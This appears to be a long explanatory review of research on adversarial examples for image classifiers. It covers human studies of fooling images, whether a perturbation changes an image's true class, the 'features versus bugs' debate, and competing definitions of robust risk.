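| 22 photographs with a noise patch | Machine's label or a random one | 87% | 73% | 50% |
| 106 textured 3D objects | Machine's label or a random one | 83% | 60% | 50% |

The second experiment tested whether people were just matching colours. The machine's second choice for the golden blob was "pretzel", which is also golden and curved, yet people tended to prefer the machine's first choices. Zhou and Firestone concluded that people can pick up "deeper features" of these images.

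In their fourth experiment, Zhou and Firestone dropped the machine from the instructions and asked "What is this?". Agreement hardly changed, which they took as a sign that the result didn't depend on asking people to think like a machine. *An Adversarial (re)Analysis of Zhou/Firestone 2019*, a blog post that reanalysed the same data, suggests that participants may have been naming what they saw all along. If a pattern has no obvious identity, asking what it is may be much the same as asking what a machine would call it.

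For the altered digits, guessing the machine's answer is clearly different from identifying the digit. A "4" that the machine classifies as a "7" still looks like a 4 to people, so the experimenters ruled out the original digit as an answer. Someone who then guesses "7" hasn't mistaken a 4 for a 7. The blog post also found that participants tended to answer "8" regardless of the machine's label.

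### How much agreement there was

In the two experiments with 48 labels, about nine in ten participants scored above chance, but the average participant matched the machine on only about five of the 48 pictures. Guessing would produce one match on average, so two matches counted as above chance. Zhou and Firestone also counted half of the participants with exactly one match. Dujmović and colleagues calculated that 45% of blindfolded participants would score above chance by this count. None of the 335 participants matched the machine on even half of the pictures.

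Agreement also varied widely between pictures, and it was at or below chance for 21 of the 48. A few of the others, such as the one the network labeled a chain-link fence, do look like that object. For at least three quarters of the pictures, the most common human answer was not the machine's. People weren't choosing at random, though. When they tried to guess the machine's label, it was among their five most popular answers for 63% of the pictures, compared with about 10% by chance.

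The number of options had a larger effect than it should have had if people were recognising the pictures. Suppose a participant recognises the machine's label with probability $p$ and otherwise guesses evenly among $k$ options. The expected agreement is

$$a = p+\frac{1-p}{k}$$

Agreement of 74% with two options gives a $p$ of about 0.48, but agreement of 10% with 48 options gives about 0.08. The pictures and the instruction were the same, so $p$ should not have changed, and this simple model must be wrong. A likely reason is that people offered two labels often reject the worse one without recognising anything. The long list may also explain part of the drop, because people often answered within a few seconds, too soon to have read all 48 labels.

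### Changing the options, the pictures and the attack

Dujmović and colleagues first varied the alternatives to the network's label. They showed participants ten of the fooling images, each with four labels. One group saw the network's label with three random ones. The other group saw it with three competing labels, which the researchers had picked because the objects they named shared visible features with the picture. For example, the network classified a picture containing a fluorescent orange curve as a volcano, and the competing labels were a lighter, a missile and a table lamp. Participants chose the network's label 49.8% of the time with random alternatives and 28.5% with competing ones, where chance was 25%. The network had chosen its label with over 99% confidence from a thousand labels, including all the competing ones.

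Agreement with the network also depended on which images people saw. The algorithm had produced five fooling images for each category, and a separate group of 100 people picked the most and least convincing. When the alternative labels were chosen at random, agreement was well above chance for the most convincing images and below chance for the least convincing, although the network was equally confident about both. Three quarters of participants had agreed with the network about one "tile roof" image, but only about 17% agreed about another. People and the network therefore don't classify tile roofs the same way in general, even if they agree about one picture.

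The kind of attack mattered too. When people chose from ten labels, with chance at 10%, agreement averaged 26% for images made to fool networks trained on photographs. For images made to fool networks trained on handwritten digits, it was 13.5% for patterned images and 10.4% for noisy ones. The researchers also made their own static-like images by following a network's gradient. When asked which of three images matched a label, people performed at chance overall and did not do significantly better than chance on any individual image.

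A pattern that fools only one network might reflect a quirk of that network, so the last experiment used 20 images that at least nine out of ten networks had labelled the same way. Zhou and Firestone had conjectured that visible attacks which transfer well would tend to produce images that people also find similar to the target. People chose the networks' label more often than chance when the alternatives were random, but less often than chance when the alternatives were competing ones.

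That last result is weaker than it seems, because the researchers based the competing labels on what 20 other people had said they saw in the same pictures. One of the researchers had also removed any pictures that looked like genuine examples of their category. The experiment shows that people see other things in these images more readily, but it can't rule out that they also see some resemblance to the machine's label. The result with random alternatives suggests that they do.

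### Which question bears on perception

Firestone reviewed the 2020 paper, and the journal published his comments with the replies. He argued that the original study had claimed only that these images are not "totally unrecognizable to human eyes", as an earlier paper had described them. He compared this to a diet, which can't be totally ineffective if 95% of dieters lose weight, even if each loses only a little. He also objected that researchers who pick competing labels by eye are using human vision to predict human vision, and he added that agreement in that experiment was still slightly above chance.

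Dujmović and colleagues accepted that picking labels by eye is risky, and said they weren't claiming that agreement would fall to chance if people could choose from all thousand labels. But they pointed out that the earlier paper had said only that unrecognisable images were possible, which remains true. They also thought Zhou and Firestone had claimed much more than this, including "surprisingly universal agreement" and a sensitivity to deeper features.

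The two sides largely accept the same numbers but disagree about what a fair test would be. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that people should have to work within the machine's limits. For example, a network labels one fooling image a crossword puzzle. A person might describe it as vertical bars on a swirling background, but the network can only choose from its list of labels. Someone given the same list might also pick "crossword puzzle" and feel confident that it is the best label available, without believing that the picture shows a crossword. Zhou and Firestone compare this to a cloud that looks like a dog but doesn't look as if it is one, a difference the network has no way to report.

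Firestone also argues that open questions miss much of what people perceive. *Can You Hear Me Now?* (Lepori and Firestone, 2022) tested this with sounds that a speech-recognition program transcribes as words but people reportedly hear as noise. When people tried to write down the words, they got at most 0.6% of the clips right. Yet when they heard a clip played both forwards and backwards, they picked the version containing speech 70.6% of the time. With a single clip, they could tell whether it was speech 62.2% of the time. They also chose the correct missing last word of a phrase in 67.6% of cases. Failing to name something is therefore poor evidence that a person perceived none of it.

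Dujmović and colleagues argue that a fair test must be as hard for people as it is for the network. People couldn't pick out "volcano" as the network did when "lighter" and "table lamp" were also options. The researchers take this as evidence that people and the network classify objects in fundamentally different ways, and that people were making educated guesses from colour and shape. The blog post has a separate objection to asking people what a machine would say, which is that the question tests whether they can work out what misled the machine. They could do that even if they saw the picture quite differently.

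Firestone and Dujmović's group also disagree about the images on which people performed at chance. Firestone accepted the result for the static-like images but suggested that the eye may be unable to resolve the detail the network uses. If so, the failure would reveal little about how people recognise objects. Dujmović and colleagues reply that one algorithm produced both the patterns people could match and those they couldn't, and that nothing suggests only the second group depends on invisible detail. This is a good answer for the patterned images, but it doesn't settle the matter for the static-like ones.

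Both sides have a point, because one measures whether a picture carries any trace of a class and the other measures what people would call the picture.

### What a human label has to specify

A human label therefore depends on the question $q$ and the set of possible answers $A$ as well as the picture $x$, so it is better to write it as $H(x; q, A)$ than as $H(x)$. Even the name of an option may matter. Firestone suspected that people had rejected the label "lesser panda" for one image only because they didn't know the name. He predicted that they would have chosen "red panda", since the image has a red patch in the middle. Dujmović and colleagues replied that this choice would only confirm that people were guessing from colour.

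Neither team let participants answer "none of these". That is arguably the right answer for many fooling images, and it corresponds to the mark $\bot$ that Tramèr and colleagues' oracle assigns to an image with no proper label. The nine-animal task of Gaziv and colleagues also lacked this option. When 60% of the answers there matched the target animal, some of the viewers who chose it might have rejected all nine animals if they could.

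Lepori and Firestone note that people set their own thresholds for what they are willing to report. If there is a "none of these" button, a cautious viewer would press it for a blurred shape that might be a cat, while a bolder viewer would press "cat", even if both saw the same thing. The instructions therefore also have to specify how sure viewers should be before they name a class.

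## Was the observer fooled, or did the image change class?

When an altered image changes a person's answer, either the person has made a mistake or the image now shows something else. Deciding which requires some authority on what the altered image shows, and the possible authorities disagree.

Three images illustrate the disagreement. The first is the spider photograph from the 2018 experiment, which many hurried viewers took for a snake. The second is a photograph of a dog, altered using a robust model so that most people report a different animal, such as a bird. The third is the golden blob that an algorithm generated and a network classified as a bagel, though it depicts no real object.

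### Six possible authorities

| Authority | Spider that looks like a snake at a glance | Dog that most people report as a bird | Generated golden blob |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source label | Spider | Dog | None exists |
| Person at a glance | Snake, for many viewers | Bird, for most viewers | Depends on the options offered |
| Person with unlimited time | Spider | Probably bird, but the tests stopped at 800 milliseconds | Probably none of the usual classes |
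| Person who can also zoom in and see the original | Spider | A dog that someone made look like a bird | There is no original |
| Physical object photographed | Spider | Dog | There was no object |
| Statistics of the data | Possibly snake | Possibly bird | Possibly bagel |

The entries for the data assume that the patterns networks respond to are real evidence about the class, which is a contested claim.

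A glance is a poor basis for the true label, because the label of an unchanged spider photograph would be "snake" at 63 milliseconds and "spider" again a second later.

Showing the viewer the original changes the question. Someone who sees both dog pictures side by side can accurately say where the altered one came from, but they get that answer from the original, so relying on their judgment mostly gives the source label. Zooming in without the original only helps the viewer see the altered picture better. Even that isn't neutral, because details that blend together at normal size become separately visible when enlarged.

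When someone alters a physical object instead of an image file, the object itself is the best authority on the true label. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, describes stickers that made recognition systems classify stop signs as yield signs, and patterned glasses that made a face-recognition system identify a 40-year-old man as the actress Milla Jovovich 87% of the time. The sign is still a stop sign, and a driver who misread it would be wrong even if every other driver misread it too. The object also takes precedence over the source label where they differ, because the label is only someone's opinion of the photograph.

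Altering a file is different because it weakens the link between the picture and the object. In the altered dog photograph, the camera recorded the dog but not the beak.

### The argument from unlimited viewing

Elsayed and colleagues asked whether they had fooled people or changed the image's true class. They argued that the perturbation can't have changed the class, because a person with no time limit generally gives the altered picture the same label as the original. They concluded that hurried viewers who gave a different label had been fooled.

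This works only if the unhurried person is right, which they assume without argument. It also uses a different standard from their own definition, which relies on the source label. Both standards give the spider photograph the same label, so the choice between them makes no difference there.

The supplement to Elsayed and colleagues' paper includes a photograph of a cat that already looked somewhat like a dog, and the altered version resembles a dog even on long observation. A budget of 8 steps was enough to strengthen the resemblance. By the source label, the picture still shows a cat, and anyone who says "dog" has been fooled. But if unhurried viewers set the label and they say "dog", the picture has changed class. The researchers did not use this image in the experiment, and it isn't typical of those they did use.

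They also acknowledged that future attempts to fool people with no time limit will need "a better ground truth signal than visual labeling by humans". So the argument covers only images on which careful viewers still agree with the source label, and it can't settle the case of the dog that most people report as a bird.

### Why neither simple standard works

If human opinion defines the truth, hurried viewers and unhurried ones are both right about the spider, and no image can fool anyone.

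Relying on the source label alone leads to a different absurdity. Take a photograph of a dog, $x$, and a photograph of a bird, $x'$, and let the perturbation be

$$\delta = x' - x$$

Then $x+\delta$ is an exact copy of the bird photograph, but its source label is "dog". For the natural photographs that Gaziv and colleagues used, such a perturbation typically has an L2 size of about 132. The source label stops being correct somewhere between 0 and 132, but we can't tell where from the label alone.

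Perturbation budgets are meant to keep changes too small to alter an image's true class, so a defender of the source label could answer that the label still holds within the budget. But checking that it holds for every perturbation the budget allows requires an authority other than the source label.

### Suitable observers in suitable conditions

Philosophers have a similar problem with colour. A red car can look brown under an orange street lamp, and someone who calls it brown is mistaken. Yet it is hard to explain what makes the car red without mentioning how it looks to people.

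One solution is to treat colour as response-dependent. As *Response-Dependence, Rigidification, and Objectivity* (1995) describes the general scheme, such an account identifies an attribute with the disposition to produce a specified response in specified beings under specified conditions. Applied to images, it would read:

$$x \text{ shows a dog} \iff \text{suitable observers in suitable conditions would call } x \text{ a dog}$$

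On this view, individual people can be wrong. The hurried viewer who says "snake" was not in suitable conditions, and neither was the person under the street lamp. The source label can also stop being correct, because suitable observers may no longer give it after a large enough change to the image.

The definition treats judgement as what makes a label true, and not only as a reliable way of finding it out. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Primary and Secondary Qualities* draws on the philosopher Crispin Wright to explain that if a quality depends on judgement in this way, the judgements of a suitable subject determine the facts about it. Similarly, according to *Response-Dependence Theories*, the way an object normally looks to people is part of what makes it red, and not merely an effect of its being red.

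Only the golden blob's appearance could make the label "bagel" right or wrong. With an ordinary photograph of a dog, the direction seems to be reversed, since people see a dog because one stood in front of the camera.

The altered dog photograph falls between these cases because "shows a dog" can mean either that the picture was taken of a dog or that it looks like one. Altering the photograph can change only what it looks like, so a viewer who says "bird" may be right about that while being wrong about what the camera photographed. The question "Did the true class change?" doesn't specify which meaning is intended.

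Training data don't show whether a classifier should name what an image looks like or what was photographed. The people who label photographs usually have only the picture, so their labels record how things look. But an unaltered photograph nearly always looks like what was photographed, so a network could be trained on millions of them without one example where the two differ.

### What makes conditions suitable

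The definition is circular if "suitable conditions" just means whatever conditions make people answer correctly. It would then hold for every property, so it would explain nothing. For example, an object is square if and only if people would call it square under conditions that ensure they judge squareness correctly, but this doesn't make squareness depend on people. *Response-Dependence Theories* therefore requires that the conditions "be capable of independent specification".

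Colour can meet this requirement, because daylight, normal eyesight and a plain background can all be described without mentioning red. In 1931, the International Commission on Illumination defined a "standard observer", using experiments in which people adjusted mixtures of coloured lights until they matched a target. Wright argued that shape is different. To judge whether something is pear-shaped, a person has to look at it from several sides while it keeps its shape, so the conditions already rely on facts about shape.

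A digital image is more like colour than like shape in this respect. It is flat, and the file doesn't change while people look at it. An experimenter could define the test conditions without mentioning dogs, by specifying an ordinary screen, a fixed size and brightness, no time limit and a "none of these" button.

The observers are harder to specify because they have to be good at recognising dogs. Testing that requires pictures with known labels, but these can be ordinary photographs if someone knows what was photographed. Yuan and colleagues did something similar by keeping only participants who scored above 95% on unaltered pictures. Excluding people who disagreed with the source labels of the altered pictures would have been circular, because those labels were in doubt.

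The same rule applies to viewing time. An experimenter can justify a longer display because it gives people more information about the picture, but not because it brings their answers back to the source label. A sensible cut-off would be the point where more time stops changing their answers.

A viewer with plenty of time may start to reason about the experiment. Someone who knows that researchers alter dog photographs might see a bird and answer "dog". That could be a good inference about where the picture came from, but it doesn't describe how the picture looks. The researchers would have to tell viewers whether to judge the picture's origin or its appearance.

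Nearly all the images that an attack tries are never seen by anyone, but they can still have the labels that people would give them, because opening an image file doesn't change its pixels. Defining a property by what people would say can give the wrong answer when looking at a thing changes it. Philosophers discuss a chameleon that is green in the dark but turns red as soon as someone switches on the light, so what people would say in good light is wrong about its colour in the dark. One repair is to apply the definition only when suitable conditions actually hold, but for images this would leave most of an attack's attempts with no true label.

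This definition still has two weaknesses. First, tests on ordinary photographs can show that observers and conditions are reliable only for such photographs, but an attack searches for images that are unlike them. Second, the definition allows individuals to be wrong but not suitable observers in suitable conditions, so nobody could ever fool those observers. Anyone who thinks the altered dog photograph has fooled even careful viewers must base the true label on something other than their judgment, such as which animal was photographed.

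On this account, the spider photograph fooled people. The dog photograph probably changed class, if people still answer "bird" when they can look for longer and reject all the labels. The correct label for the golden blob is whatever careful viewers would call it, which may well not be one of the labels offered.

### The case for the data

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) challenges the idea that human vision should be the standard. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argue that networks respond to patterns that really predict the label, many of which people can't see. Training only for accuracy doesn't favor ears or a tail over any other pattern that predicts "cat" equally well. They call adversarial images a "fundamentally *human* phenomenon" because the patterns are fragile only under a notion of similarity that people chose.

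They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number. With two classes, labelled $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[y\cdot f(x)\big]\ge\rho \qquad \text{for some } \rho>0$$

It is robustly useful if some correlation remains after the worst allowed perturbation of each image:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta} y\cdot f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma \qquad \text{for some } \gamma>0$$

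Here $\Delta$ is the set of allowed perturbations. A non-robust feature passes the first test and fails the second.

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether networks use such features by building a training set that looks mislabelled. For example, they took a photograph of a dog and added a small perturbation that made an ordinary network classify it as a cat. They then changed the label to "cat", although people would still see a dog. They did this for the whole training set, trained a new network on it, and tested that network on unaltered photographs with their normal labels.

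If the perturbations had only exploited quirks of the old network, the new one should have learned nothing useful from them, but it performed much better than a network that had learned nothing.

| Training set | Accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on unaltered Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed towards a random class and relabelled | 63.3% | 87.9% |
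| Perturbed towards a class set by a fixed rule and relabelled | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The result for the fixed rule is lower but more informative. Under that rule, every dog might get the label "frog", so a network that learned from visible shapes would label real dogs as frogs and score close to zero. To reach 43.7%, the network must have relied on something in the perturbations that also occurs in real photographs of the target class. This also helps explain transfer, because networks that learn the same fragile patterns will misclassify images with the same perturbations.

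### What the replies changed

The online journal *Distill* published a set of replies, several with new experiments. In one of them, *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) tested whether the perturbations had added faint traces of robust features. A linear classifier using only robust features reached 23.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after training on the randomly relabelled images, so these features explain part of that result. After training on the images relabelled by the fixed rule, it reached only 6.81%, which is below chance, so robust features don't explain that more informative result.

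*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) argues that the experiment is a special case of learning from another model's errors. Wallace trained a network on unperturbed photographs whose labels were all wrong, and it still generalised to the original test set. In *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), the original team replied that this result supports their view. For example, a mediocre network may associate green backgrounds with frogs and label a horse on grass "frog". A new network trained on that label learns the same association, which helps it recognise real frogs.

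The most important reply is *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019). Nakkiran changed the attack so that each perturbation had to mislead one network while ten others still classified the image correctly. With a budget of 8/255, these images misled their target 98.6% of the time. They misled a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for images made with ordinary projected gradient descent. When he repeated the relabelling experiment with the fixed rule, the new network got 2.5% of the original labels right, compared with 23.7% for the ordinary attack. It had instead learned to give the visible objects the wrong labels.

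Nakkiran also built a task with no fragile patterns to find. A network had to tell nearly black images from nearly white ones, and a simple classifier could have withstood changes of 0.9 to every pixel. But some training labels were wrong, and after the network memorised them, a change of 0.01 could flip its answer on almost every test image. Engstrom and colleagues accepted that faults like this can produce adversarial images. They had claimed only that useful fragile features also exist, so repairing the faults would not remove the problem.

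In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) later questioned how useful these features are. They trained networks by four methods: naming the class, matching altered copies of the same image, filling in missing patches and removing noise. For each method, they compared accuracy after training on only robust or only non-robust features with accuracy after training on normal photographs. On CIFAR-10, robust features kept at least 79% of the normal accuracy under all four methods, while non-robust features kept as little as 31%. They concluded that non-robust features are closer to shortcuts for one kind of training. Both kinds of feature were extracted from networks trained to name classes, so the source of the features alone doesn't explain the gap.

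### Does a predictive pattern make the label true?

Even if the patterns are real, the dog relabelled "cat" isn't necessarily a cat. In the frog example, green backgrounds do predict frogs, but putting a horse on grass doesn't make it a frog. A pattern is evidence only while it keeps its usual connection to what it predicts, and the attacker has deliberately broken that connection.

The data aren't independent of human judgement either. A feature counts as useful in these experiments if it predicts $y$, and $y$ is a label that people gave. Ilyas and colleagues found patterns that people can't see but that predict how people will label ordinary photographs. That is a real discovery about networks, but it doesn't justify using the data to overrule people's judgement of an altered photograph.

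Buckner connects this with a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Something is "grue" if it is green before some future time $t$ or blue after it. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the observations support "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, even though the two claims differ about emeralds after $t$. In the same way, two classifiers may give the same labels to all natural photographs but different labels to altered ones, and no number of natural photographs will show which classifier is right.

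The philosopher W. V. Quine answered that evolution shaped people's sense of similarity, because noticing green things helped their ancestors survive and noticing grue ones would not have. This gives some reason to trust human categories, but as Buckner points out, the reason is purely practical, and Quine expected mature sciences to discard everyday similarity when something else predicted better. In protein folding, for example, scientists might need patterns that people can't grasp. So Quine's answer favours the human standard for naming animals in pictures, but doesn't make it right for every task.

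Buckner also argues that a predictive pattern may be an artefact, produced when an instrument or method interacts with the world, rather than noise or part of the world itself. In lens flare, for example, the bright rings in a photograph are a good sign that there was a strong light nearby, but there were no rings in the scene. If non-robust features are like this, a network can use them successfully on ordinary photographs even though they reveal little about the objects. Buckner argues that researchers need a theory of neural networks' artefacts before they can tell whether non-robust features are among them.

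Scientists often look for artefacts by repeating a measurement with a different instrument. Li and colleagues' comparison of four training methods is a similar test, and non-robust features did badly on it. But a pattern that only one method can use might still be real, just as many birds can see colour differences that people can't.

### What the perturbations contain

Adversarial perturbations that look like noise can contain recognisable shapes. In *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023) suspected that a perturbation from a single network contains only fragments of these shapes, mixed with noise specific to that network. To reduce this noise, they averaged 2,700 perturbations for each photograph, one for each combination of 270 networks and ten slightly noisy copies of the photograph. People shown only the averaged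 perturbation picked the original object from 20 classes 80.7% of the time, compared with 5% expected from guessing.

For these untargeted attacks, the shapes were mostly a faint negative of the object. Adding the negative to a photograph of a tree frog lowered the frog's contrast, and one network then classified the image as an African chameleon. With targeted attacks, Menn and colleagues more often saw features of the new class.

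They also split the averaged perturbations into the part covering the object and the part covering the background. The object part alone reduced the accuracy of four networks from 81.8% to between 32% and 37%, while the background part left it above 60%. This counts against the idea that attacks work only through patterns that mean nothing to people. But the people in this study saw contrast-adjusted averages of the perturbations, so the result doesn't show that they would see anything different in the altered photographs. Removing some of the evidence for an image's original class, such as a frog, also doesn't make it an image of another class, such as a chameleon.

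Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, look for the cause inside the network. A network can represent more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions, which is called superposition. If feature $i$ has direction $\vec f_i$ and strength $a_i$, the unwanted signal that the other features add to feature $j$ is

$$\sum_{i\neq j} a_i\,\langle \vec f_i,\vec f_j\rangle$$

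The angle brackets measure how much two directions overlap. In normal images few features are active at once, so the sum stays small and has little effect on the network's output. An attacker can slightly activate many unrelated features whose overlaps add up to a strong signal for "cat", even though the picture contains nothing cat-like.

In small artificial networks that represented 100 features with 20 units, more superposition made the network more vulnerable, and adversarial training reduced superposition. The evidence from a real image classifier is less direct, because Gorton and Lewis couldn't change its superposition or measure it exactly. Instead, they used a second network that reconstructs the classifier's internal activity from a few features at a time. The reconstruction worked better for robust models, as expected if their features overlap less. They acknowledge that they can't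 say how much superposition contributes to vulnerability in real networks.

If they are right, many adversarial answers are errors by any standard, because the "cat" signal comes from the network's own wiring. The relabelling experiment is hard to square with this account. A second network learned something from the perturbations that helped with real photographs, so the perturbations can't have been arbitrary. Gorton and Lewis suggest that attacks encode interfering combinations of useful circuits, but they did not test this.

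Both kinds of explanation may be true of different images. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, sort adversarial images by showing them to four retrained copies of the attacked network. They measure how far the perturbation moves the copies' average output, $\tilde f$, and divide by the usual distance between unaltered images of the two classes, $\rho$:

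$$JS_\Delta=\frac{JS\big(\tilde f(x),\tilde f(x+\delta)\big)}{\rho}$$

$JS$ is a standard distance between two sets of predicted probabilities. A score near 1 means that the copies' predictions for the altered image are as far from those for the original as their predictions for a real image of the other class would be. A score near 0 means that the perturbation exploited a quirk of one network, which Crawford and colleagues call an adversarial bug. They stress that most images probably fall somewhere between the two.

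The quirks are also fragile. When Crawford and colleagues applied the small random crops, flips, rotations and colour changes used in training, 85.7% of the images designed to mislead only one network went back to their source label, while 95.1% of images from a standard attack kept the wrong label. If an image misleads only one network and small changes like these restore its source label, neither people nor the statistics of the data support the network's original answer.

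Weak attacks on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network often produced quirks that copies of the network did not share, while stronger attacks mostly changed patterns that the copies had in common. Adversarial training protected well against the quirks, and substantially changing the shared patterns for a robust CIFAR-10 model took a budget of about 32 steps. On larger photographs, perturbations from robust models change most people's answers at a typical size of 20 steps. The images and measures differ too much for a close comparison, but adversarial training seems to remove the clearest errors first. If so, the images that still defeat a robust model are more likely to be ones that people would also label differently.

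## How can robustness be defined so that real changes of label are counted correctly?

Suppose an altered photograph of a dog looks like a bird, and a model answers "bird". The usual formula for robust error counts this as a failure because it compares the answer with the original photograph's label. Researchers have proposed two other definitions that don't penalise the model here, but both depend on the true label of the altered image, which the usual formula doesn't use.

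To compare the definitions, assume for now that an oracle $\mathcal{O}$ gives every image exactly one true label. Let $f$ be the classifier, and let $B_\varepsilon(x)$ be the ball around $x$, the set of images an attacker can reach from $x$ within the budget.

### Three ways to count failures

Gourdeau (2023), in *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks*, compares two of the main definitions. Constant-in-the-ball risk is the usual one:

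$$R^{C}_\varepsilon(f)=\Pr_{x}\big[\exists z\in B_\varepsilon(x): f(z)\neq \mathcal{O}(x)\big]$$

One definition of robust risk is the probability that, somewhere in the ball of allowed changes around an image, the model's answer differs from the original image's label. To avoid this error, a model has to label the original correctly and give the same label throughout the ball.

Exact-in-the-ball risk differs by one symbol:

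$$R^{E}_\varepsilon(f)=\Pr_{x}\big[\exists z\in B_\varepsilon(x): f(z)\neq \mathcal{O}(z)\big]$$

The model now has to match the true label at every point in the ball, so its prediction must change wherever the true label does.

Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2019), in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, instead count only perturbations that leave the true label unchanged. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023), in *Reliable learning in challenging environments*, give this label-preserving definition as a loss for each input. Averaged over inputs, it is

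$$R^{L}_\varepsilon(f)=\Pr_{x}\big[\exists z\in B_\varepsilon(x): \mathcal{O}(z)=\mathcal{O}(x)\ \text{and}\ f(z)\neq \mathcal{O}(z)\big]$$

Suggala and colleagues also subtract any mistake that the model makes before the attack, because they regard it as ordinary error:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\max_{\substack{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon\\ \mathcal{O}(x+\delta)=\mathcal{O}(x)}}\mathbf{1}\{f(x+\delta)\neq\mathcal{O}(x)\}-\mathbf{1}\{f(x)\neq\mathcal{O}(x)\}\Big]$$

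Suppose the oracle labels the dog that now looks like a bird as "bird". A model that answers "bird" fails under the constant-in-the-ball definition and passes under the exact-in-the-ball one. A model that still answers "dog" has made an invariance error, but it passes under the constant-in-the-ball definition and fails only under the exact-in-the-ball one.

The label-preserving definition excludes this image whatever the model answers, so the model is no longer penalized for correctly answering "bird", but it isn't penalized for answering "dog" either. "Dog" would count as a mistake only if an attacker could also produce the same picture from a photograph of a real bird.

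### A worked example in one dimension

Suppose each input is a single number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. The true label is "high" from 0.5 upwards and "low" below that. An attacker can move any input by up to 0.1.

The table compares a perfect classifier with two others. One has its boundary at 0.55, so it wrongly answers "low" between 0.5 and 0.55. The other always answers "low".

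| Classifier | Ordinary error | Constant-in-the-ball | Exact-in-the-ball | Label-preserving | Label-preserving, ordinary error subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary at 0.5 (perfect) | 0 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Boundary at 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Always "low" | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0 |

The perfect classifier never gives a wrong answer, but an attacker can push any input between 0.4 and 0.6 across the boundary. The constant-in-the-ball definition therefore counts a fifth of all inputs as failures.

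With the boundary at 0.55, an attacker can push inputs across it from anywhere between 0.45 and 0.65. That range is again 0.20 wide, so the usual definition gives this classifier the same score as the perfect one. The classifier's mistakes all lie between 0.5 and 0.55, and an attacker can reach them from anywhere between 0.4 and 0.65, so the exact-in-the-ball definition gives it 0.25, which does set it apart from the perfect classifier. The label-preserving definition counts only the inputs in that range whose true label is already "high", those between 0.5 and 0.65, which gives 0.15. A third of those inputs were misclassified before the attack, so subtracting ordinary error leaves 0.10.

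The subtracted version shouldn't be used alone. As the last row shows, a classifier that always answers "low" scores a perfect 0 because an attack can't make it any worse.

Under the usual definition, a classifier with its boundary anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6 scores 0.20, the lowest possible score. An attacker can move both 0.4 and 0.6 to 0.5, and any answer the classifier gives there is wrong for one of them. The same is true of every pair of inputs 0.2 apart on opposite sides of the true boundary. A classifier with its boundary at 0.6 therefore ties for the best score, although it mislabels a tenth of all inputs.

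Frank (2024), in *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier*, proves a limit on this kind of damage in one dimension. If the inputs are uniform on an interval, or if the labels contain no randomness, the boundaries of the best classifiers under the usual definition essentially stay within the perturbation budget of the true boundaries. Frank also notes that classifiers tied for best can differ in ordinary accuracy, so choosing carefully among them could preserve some of that accuracy.

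### What happens as the budget grows

In the worked example, the perfect classifier's constant-in-the-ball risk is twice the budget. At a budget of 0.25, its risk is 0.50, the same as that of the classifier that always answers "low". At any larger budget, the perfect classifier has the higher risk of the two.

Gourdeau's comparison describes the extreme case, where the attacker can turn any input into any other. The best classifier under the constant-in-the-ball definition then gives every input the same label, while the best one under the exact-in-the-ball definition gives every input its true label.

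For some tasks, even the smallest possible budget allows the true label to change. Suppose the inputs are strings of zeros and ones, all equally likely, and the label records whether the number of ones is odd. Flipping any bit changes the true label, so the perfect classifier has a constant-in-the-ball risk of 1, while one that always outputs the same label has a risk of one half.

The exact-in-the-ball definition always gives a perfect classifier a risk of zero, but it is very strict with imperfect ones. In the worked example, once the attacker can move inputs by 0.5, the classifier with its boundary at 0.55 has a risk of 1, because every input can reach its small region of mistakes. Under the label-preserving definition, its risk never exceeds 0.5, because only "high" inputs can reach that region without changing their true label.

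Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, found an equally strict limit on robustness for strings of $n$ bits that are all equally likely. If a classifier mislabels 1% of the strings, an attacker who can flip about $1.17\sqrt{n}$ bits can turn half of all strings into ones it mislabels. For strings of 10,000 bits, that is about 117 flips. The result holds for every classifier and every labelling rule, but only for this distribution, which doesn't resemble that of photographs.

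### Who can supply the missing labels

Anyone with a labelled dataset can test a model under the constant-in-the-ball definition, because it uses only the original input's true label. The other two definitions require the true label of every altered input an attack might try. As Balcan and colleagues point out, those inputs may lie outside the natural data.

The choice of definition affects what a model can learn as well as how researchers test it. In an example from Gourdeau, the inputs are strings of bits, and the true labeling rule is either "copy the first bit" or "copy the second bit". The first two bits always match in the natural data, so the learner cannot tell from any number of examples which rule is correct. If an attacker flips one of those bits, the two rules give different labels, and any answer is wrong under one of them. Averaged over both rules, the exact-in-the-ball risk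 is therefore at least one half, however much data the learner has.

Gourdeau extends the argument to prove that no learner can efficiently guarantee a low exact-in-the-ball risk for every data distribution, even if the attacker can flip only one bit. The only exceptions are trivial classes, which contain either one function or two that disagree everywhere. Goodman's puzzle about "grue" has the same structure.

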